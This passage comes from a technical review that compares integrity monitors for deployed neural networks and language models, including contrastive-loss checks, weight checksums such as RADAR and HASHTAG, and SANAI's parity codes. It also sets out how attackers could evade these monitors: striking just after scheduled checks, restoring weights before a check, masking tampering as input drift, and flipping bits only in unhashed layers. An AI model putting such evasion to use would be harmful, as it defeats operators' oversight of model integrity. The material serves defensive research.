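When a clean copy of the model is available, comparing the two models' answers is often better than comparing their losses. CFDR misses the swap of "dog" and "truck" weights, but the answers would differ on the first photograph of a dog. Comparing answers would also expose a backdoor if the operator ran both models on an input containing the trigger.

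This method works only if the copy is clean and an attacker who can reach the running model cannot also reach the copy. The two models must also run on similar enough software and hardware, or small differences in rounding will look like tampering. A defender with a protected copy of the weights can also compare it directly with the stored ones, so running both models is most useful when the fault might be in the code or the hardware. Many of the deployments that Karamat and colleagues describe have no such copy.

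Running the copy only after an alarm saves computation, but it then can't catch tampering that the first monitor missed. Running it all the time removes this limit but takes much more computation (see "What the checks cost beside normal inference").

#### Monitoring the inputs separately

A separate monitor can measure the inputs without using the classifier's weights. TERMon's two input features do this with simple pixel statistics. DRAM's autoencoder could do it in more detail, and because it is a separate network, tampering with the classifier would not change its loss. If CFDR's loss rose while the autoencoder's stayed normal, changed weights would be a more likely cause than changed inputs.

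This inference assumes that the input monitor reacts to every change that affects the classifier's loss. It may not, since the table of DRAM results shows that different self-supervised losses responded very differently to the same images. A change in the mix of subjects could be especially misleading. The all-frog batch that raises CFDR's loss might not raise the autoencoder's, and the operator would then wrongly blame the weights.

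Tampering can also be mistaken for a change in the inputs. If both monitors raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed, but the weights may have changed too. An attacker could wait for bad weather or send unusual inputs so that the rise in loss seems to come from the inputs alone. A fault in the autoencoder's own weights could also make the inputs appear to have changed.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts the reference to mild changes in the inputs, so that only more serious changes raise an alarm. This would suit a camera whose pictures darken every evening. The method also tries to detect when the correct answers for the same inputs have changed, which normally requires labels. In a tamper monitor, a reference that adapts to gradual changes in the scores could also adapt to the effects of gradual damage to the weights, causing the monitor to miss it.

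## What the checks cost beside normal inference

Running a clean copy beside the deployed model doubles the computation for every request and the memory for the weights. Every check that uses fewer resources either covers less of the model or runs less often. If a check runs less often, a tampered model serves more requests before the operator finds out.

### Extra passes for a contrastive loss

Wang and colleagues describe CFDR's check as running alongside inference, but the loss can't reuse the ordinary pass through the encoder, because that pass processes the unaltered photograph. The check needs two altered views of each photograph, so a batch of N photographs requires 2N more encoder passes. The remaining work is small. With 64 photographs and vectors of 128 numbers, computing all the similarities takes about 520,000 multiplications, while the encoder's first layer alone takes about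 2.4 million for a single 32 × 32 view.

Suppose the monitor runs one check every M inferences, an attack is equally likely at any point between two checks, and the next check always detects it. Then

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{2N}{M}, \qquad \text{average exposed inferences} = \frac{M}{2}$$

where exposed inferences are those that the tampered model serves before the check. The two quantities multiply to N, so cutting the exposure in half doubles the overhead. With N = 64, an overhead of 1% means M = 12,800 and 6,400 exposed inferences. At 10% overhead the exposure is 640. A server that handles 100 photographs a second gets through 6,400 in about a minute, but a wildlife camera that takes ten an hour needs 27 days.

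Smaller batches allow more frequent checks for the same overhead, but each check is noisier. If a check detects the damage with probability d, the average exposure becomes M(1/d − 1/2). The table uses the invented CFDR example, in which the batch loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 at N = 64. It assumes that this noise scales as 1/√N, the threshold stays at three standard deviations, and the overhead stays at 1%. A loss increase of 0.6 corresponds to the damaged encoder in that example, and an increase of 1.8 corresponds to complete collapse.

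| Batch size | Inferences between checks | Exposed, rise of 0.3 | Exposed, rise of 0.6 | Exposed, rise of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,800 | 19,200 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 46,000 | 4,800 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 800 | 65,000 | 11,600 | 460 |

With small batches, a monitor detects a collapsed model much sooner but subtle damage much later. It also raises more false alarms, since a monitor with batches of 16 runs four times as many checks on the same traffic as one with batches of 64. An operator could combine frequent small checks with occasional large ones.

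Using the unaltered photograph as one of the two views would halve the extra passes, because the ordinary pass already computes its features. The reference value would have to be computed the same way. Wang and colleagues did not test this setup, and the loss might separate clean from damaged models less well, since SimCLR trains on two altered views.

### Idle time, memory and training

A device with quiet periods can run its checks then, which uses energy but does not delay users. But tampering can then go undetected for as long as the busy period lasts. A shop camera that checks itself only after closing time would not detect an attack made at opening time until the end of the day.

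A fixed schedule also lets an attacker who knows it strike just after a check and affect M inferences instead of M/2. With write access, the attacker could even restore the weights before the next check. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers mounted weight attacks at runtime to get around periodic checks. Starting a check at random, with probability 1/M after each inference, prevents attackers from timing their attacks this way and has the same overhead, but the average exposure is then M for every attacker.

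CFDR needs little memory. For a ResNet-18, a projection head of SimCLR's usual shape has about 328,000 weights, or 3% of the network. The monitor can process the views a few at a time because it only has to keep their short vectors until the end. Saving 64 CIFAR-10 images for a later check takes about 200 kilobytes.

Training takes far more computation than monitoring. If Wang and colleagues used all 50,000 training images, their 1,000 epochs with two views per image required 100 million training passes. Li and colleagues trained a conventional ResNet-20 on the same data for 200 epochs, or 10 million passes. If a training pass takes about three times as much computation as an inference pass, a common rule of thumb, the longer schedule adds the equivalent of 270 million inferences. A service that classifies a million photographs a day, with monitoring adding 1% to its inference computation,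 would take 74 years to use that much on monitoring. The extra training is still practical for a small network, but it is a reason not to retrain a large existing model just to get the alarm.

### The price of stored inputs and clean copies

The same formula covers tests with stored inputs. A test that needs k passes has an average exposure of k/2 divided by the overhead. At 1% overhead, a test with one stored image runs every 100 inferences and leaves an average of 50 inferences exposed, while a test with ten images leaves 500 exposed. A contrastive check with 64 photographs takes 128 passes, so it uses 128 times as much compute as a test with one image. The extra compute is justified only if the check detects damage that the one-image test misses.

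Rerunning 1% of live requests on a clean copy of the model adds 1% to computation and requires memory for a second set of weights. On average, it takes about 100 requests to detect damage that changes every answer and about 10,000 to detect damage that changes one answer in 100.

### Monitors that use the ordinary pass

Some monitors reuse numbers that the model already computes, so they can check every inference. Chen and colleagues timed ten compiled classifiers with and without BitShield on a 32-core processor. BitShield increased the time per inference by 2.47% on average. The smallest increase was 0.43%, for GoogLeNet on handwritten digits, and the largest was 8.22%, for ResNet50 on ImageNet, from 33.2 to 35.9 milliseconds.

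Chen and colleagues attribute the highest figure to the larger last layer. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, the gradient has about 2 million entries, compared with about 20,000 for ten classes. The product formula given earlier would yield the same norm from one sum over the class probabilities and one over the features, using about 3,000 absolute values in total. A version that detects only weight damage and needs less computation therefore seems possible, but it would leave fewer steps in which to hide the code checksum.

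Geissler and colleagues advertise an overhead of as little as 0.3% for their activation monitor. That figure comes from object detectors, where a monitor reduced to two or three layers added between 0.3% and 1.6%. On image classifiers, the reduced monitor added 10.7% for ResNet-50 and 53.8% for AlexNet. Geissler and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifiers having fewer parameters, but AlexNet has about as many as the YOLO detector they used. A likelier reason is that AlexNet does much less arithmetic per image, so a similar amount of monitoring takes a larger share of the time.

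TERMon's reported speed is for its decision logic, which Sateesan and Dushku built on a programmable chip. Comparing eight features with their ranges takes two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds at the highest clock rate. The circuit uses 3,733 lookup tables (the chip's basic units of logic) and 6,121 flip-flops (its basic units of storage), about 7% and 6% of those available on a small chip. Its estimated power is 151 milliwatts.

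These figures exclude computing the features, which the prototype does in software. Dedicated circuits for this would probably be small, because the features need only running sums, counts, maximums and a few output statistics. Sateesan and Dushku leave those circuits and an end-to-end measurement to future work.

The circuit also doesn't scale well to many classes. It stores 5,760 bits for ten classes, mostly patterns whose total size grows with the square of the number of classes. For 1,000 classes, these patterns would take about 32 million bits, or 4 megabytes. A single set of ranges for all classes avoids this growth and detected random weight damage equally well.

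Computing a language model's next-token loss takes no second pass over the prompt, but it may add work in the output layer. To start generating an answer, a server needs token scores only at the prompt's last position, whereas the loss requires them at every position. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output layer takes about 525 million multiplications per token, compared with roughly 7 billion in the rest of the model. Computing the loss on every prompt could therefore add 7% to 8% to the work of reading prompts, and computing it on one in ten would add less than 1%.

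### Short signatures: RADAR and HASHTAG

A weight check has to read every weight it covers. Inference reads the weights too, so a check costs least on the path from main memory to the processor. RADAR works there, on models with 8-bit weights. It gives each weight $w_t$ in a group a sign $k_t$ of +1 or −1 from a secret key, adds up the results and keeps two bits of the sum:

$$M = \sum_t k_t w_t, \qquad S_A = \left\lfloor \frac{M}{256} \right\rfloor \bmod 2, \qquad S_B = \left\lfloor \frac{M}{128} \right\rfloor \bmod 2$$

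Suppose a group's sum is 40, so both bits are 0. Flipping the top bit of a weight changes it by 128. If the sum falls to −88, both bits become 1 and the signature no longer matches. A second flip in the same direction lowers the sum to −216, which returns $S_B$ to 0 but leaves $S_A$ at 1, so the signature still doesn't match. Two flips in opposite directions cancel, but an attacker without the key can't tell which pairs those are. RADAR also interleaves the groups, building each one from weights stored far apart, so neighboring flips rarely land in the same group.

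Flipping a weight's second-highest bit changes the sum by 64 and alters the signature only about half the time. An attacker restricted to that bit needed about 30 flips to do as much damage to a ResNet-20 as ten top-bit flips. Li and colleagues add a third signature bit to detect such attacks.

The RADAR paper compares RADAR with a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a standard error-detecting code, on a simulated eight-core Arm processor that classifies one image at a time. The RADAR times in the table include interleaving. Without it, the overhead was 3.6% for ResNet-20 and 0.6% for ResNet-18.

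| Network | Time per image | Added by RADAR | Added by CRC | Storage for RADAR | Storage for CRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 66.3 ms | 3.5 ms (5.3%) | 17.9 ms (27%) | 8.2 KB | 28.7 KB |
| ResNet-18 | 3,268 ms | 60 ms (1.8%) | 317 ms (9.7%) | 5.6 KB | 36.4 KB |

The CRC takes longer than RADAR, but it is guaranteed to detect any one or two flipped bits in a group, while RADAR concentrates on the top bits. Both checks add less time per image when the server processes images in batches, because each weight then needs only one check per batch. With 64 images in a batch, RADAR's 60 milliseconds would be about 0.03% of the total time.

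Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, instead compute an 8-bit hash, a short number that depends on all the weights, for each of a few chosen layers. The method uses a secret table T that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. It goes through the layer's weights $x_1, x_2, \dots$ one byte at a time:

$$h_i = T\left[\,h_{i-1} \oplus x_i\,\right]$$

where ⊕ is the XOR operation described earlier. T never gives the same output for two different inputs, so once a single changed weight has altered h, every later value of h differs too. One changed weight in a hashed layer therefore always changes the hash. If two or more weights change, a later change can cancel an earlier one, with a probability of about 1 in 256.

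Javaheripi and Koushanfar hash only the layers in which changing the sign of weights would raise the model's error most. They ran the progressive bit search attack 50 times on each of six networks, and hashing between one and five layers was enough to detect every attack without a false alarm. But they chose the smallest number of layers that caught all of these attacks, so the perfect detection rate partly reflects that choice. They also allow the attacker to know which layers are hashed, but the attack they ran did not try to avoid those layers. An attacker who flipped bits only in the other layers would go undetected, but might need more flips.

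Javaheripi and Koushanfar's method needed at most 1.3 kilobytes of storage, and hashing took 0.1 to 1.8 milliseconds on an embedded processor. They claim a relative runtime 175 to 183 times lower than RADAR's. Much of that gap comes from the baseline, because they divide the hashing time by the inference time on the same board's slow processor, where ResNet-18 takes 20.9 seconds per run, compared with 3.3 seconds in RADAR's simulation. They also hashed only seven of that network's 21 layers for this comparison, whereas RADAR covers all of them. Hashing time was still low when measured against inference on the board's graphics processor, at up to 0.8% of the inference time.

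A language model that uses all its weights for every token spends most of its time reading them from memory when it generates text for one user. Hashing the whole model should therefore take about as long as generating one token, if hashing is as fast as reading the weights from memory. One full check per 1,000 tokens would add about 0.1% to generation time, and tampering would go undetected for an average of 500 tokens.

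### SANAI's parity inside the weights

RADAR and HASHTAG store their signatures separately and can't restore the original values. *SANAI* describes an error-correcting code that can restore them. The method stores the code's extra bits (parity) in the low-order bits of less sensitive weights, so the model takes up no more memory.

For language models with 8-bit weights, the code protects the top four bits of each weight in the most sensitive layers. It combines these bits from 12 weights into a 48-bit message, adds 88 parity bits and can correct up to 12 errors. Each weight has one sign bit, so an attack on sign bits alone can cause at most 12 errors in a message, which the code can always correct. A secret key determines which weights share a message, which makes it hard for an attacker to put more than 12 errors in one message.

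This protection can't cover the whole model because the unprotected weights have to store the parity bits. Each protected weight needs 88/12, or about 7.3, parity bits, and each unprotected weight can hold five, so at most 41% of the weights can be protected. The paper gives a ceiling of 48%, which its formula yields for three protected bits per weight instead of four.

Changes to the unprotected weights can still greatly reduce accuracy. In one test on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the code corrected every error in the protected 10% of the weights, but accuracy was still only 1.5% because the attack had also changed weights in the other 90%.

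The method worked well on language models where its protection applies. In 20 trials on Qwen2-0.5B with between 1 and 100 flips, it detected and corrected every attack and raised no false alarms, though 20 trials are too few to rule out a miss rate of up to 14%. SilentStriker, an attack designed to keep text fluent, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on a multiple-choice exam from 70% to 37% with 160 flips, and the code restored it to 70%.

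SilentStriker raised that model's perplexity only from 10.9 to 12.3, which adds 0.12 to the loss per token. With the token variation assumed earlier, a next-token monitor would need about 5,500 independent tokens to detect such a rise 90% of the time with 1% false alarms, while the parity check needs no text.

SANAI's low hardware overhead figures are for a simpler design, which checks blocks of 16 weights as they load and detects errors without correcting them. Synthesized for a small accelerator running a CIFAR-10 classifier, this checker adds 0.41% to the chip's area and 0.63% to its dynamic power, with no wait cycles. It also lengthens the longest signal path by 2.5%, so a chip already running at its maximum clock rate might have to slow down slightly. A version that corrects errors as weights load would need a buffer as large as the weight file, and it would miscorrect 44% to 47% of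 blocks with too many errors to fix. The simpler checker therefore leaves correction to software, and the figures don't include that software's overhead on a large language model.

### Coverage, delay and cost compared

The delays in the table assume that the check detects the change.

| Check | What it covers | Delay | Added cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFDR | Encoder, including its code; not the classifier layer | 6,400 inferences on average at 1% overhead | 128 passes per batch of 64; no published timing | 22 attacked versions of one network; no detection or false alarm rate |
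| BitShield | Weights that affect the gradient norm; program code | Checks every inference | 2.47% of time on average, up to 8.22% | Caught 92.2% of weight attacks that went ahead |
| Geissler and colleagues' monitor | Memory faults and altered inputs that shift activations | Checks every inference | 0.3–1.6% for object detectors, 10.7% and 53.8% for classifiers | Up to about 96% precision and 98% recall, mostly on random faults |
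| TERMon | Damage visible in eight features | Within 12 inferences for the least-flagged damaged model | Two cycles plus unmeasured feature extraction | Random flips in one small classifier |
| RADAR | Mainly the top bit of every weight | Before the weights enter the calculation | 0.6–5.3% of time, simulated | About 9.6 of 10 chosen flips on ResNet-18 |
| HASHTAG | All bits in the hashed layers | During the same inference | 0.1–1.8 ms | All attacks on six networks, with layers chosen to achieve this |
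| SANAI's hardware checker | Single flips in any block | As weights load | 0.41% of area, 0.63% of dynamic power | Tests on one small accelerator; language model tests used software correction |

The percentages cannot be compared directly because they come from different networks and machines. The differences in coverage and delay are more reliable because they follow from how each check works.

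### When a behavior check adds something

A behavior check adds little to the detection of changes to stored weights if the operator has a trustworthy record of the weights and a protected place to run the comparison. A full checksum covers every layer, is unaffected by changes in the inputs, and takes less computation than a contrastive check that leaves thousands of inferences exposed. If a checksum covers only some layers, extending it to the rest is usually a better use of computation than adding CFDR.

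A weight checksum cannot detect faults in the computation, such as the flips in temporary activations that Geissler and colleagues included in their tests, because the stored weights stay correct. A contrastive check would rarely detect momentary faults either. Such a fault usually affects one inference, and at 1% overhead almost all of them happen outside the monitor's own passes, so only a monitor that examines every inference can catch them. A lasting fault, such as a damaged arithmetic unit or altered code, would also affect the monitor's passes, so CFDR could detect it even though a weight checksum would not.

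A behavior check can also serve as a backup when an attacker has disabled a checksum's comparison routine, as can happen in the compiled programs that BitShield protects. The behavior check has to be harder to disable than the checksum, so running both in the same unprotected process adds little protection. TERMon partly meets this requirement by using a separate circuit, but the circuit still receives its features from software that an attacker might control.

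Users of a model behind an API can check only its behavior. CFDR doesn't help them, because computing the loss requires vectors from inside the network, which an API normally doesn't return. Tests of output probabilities and stored prompts work through an API, at the low prices Chauvin and colleagues report.

Where recovery takes a lot of resources, as on a satellite, an operator can run a low-overhead checksum continuously and a behavior check only after a mismatch, to judge how urgent the repair is. The behavior check then adds almost no overhead in normal operation. If its result is normal, the operator can delay the repair when the likely cause is radiation, but not when it is an attacker, because a backdoored model would also pass the check.
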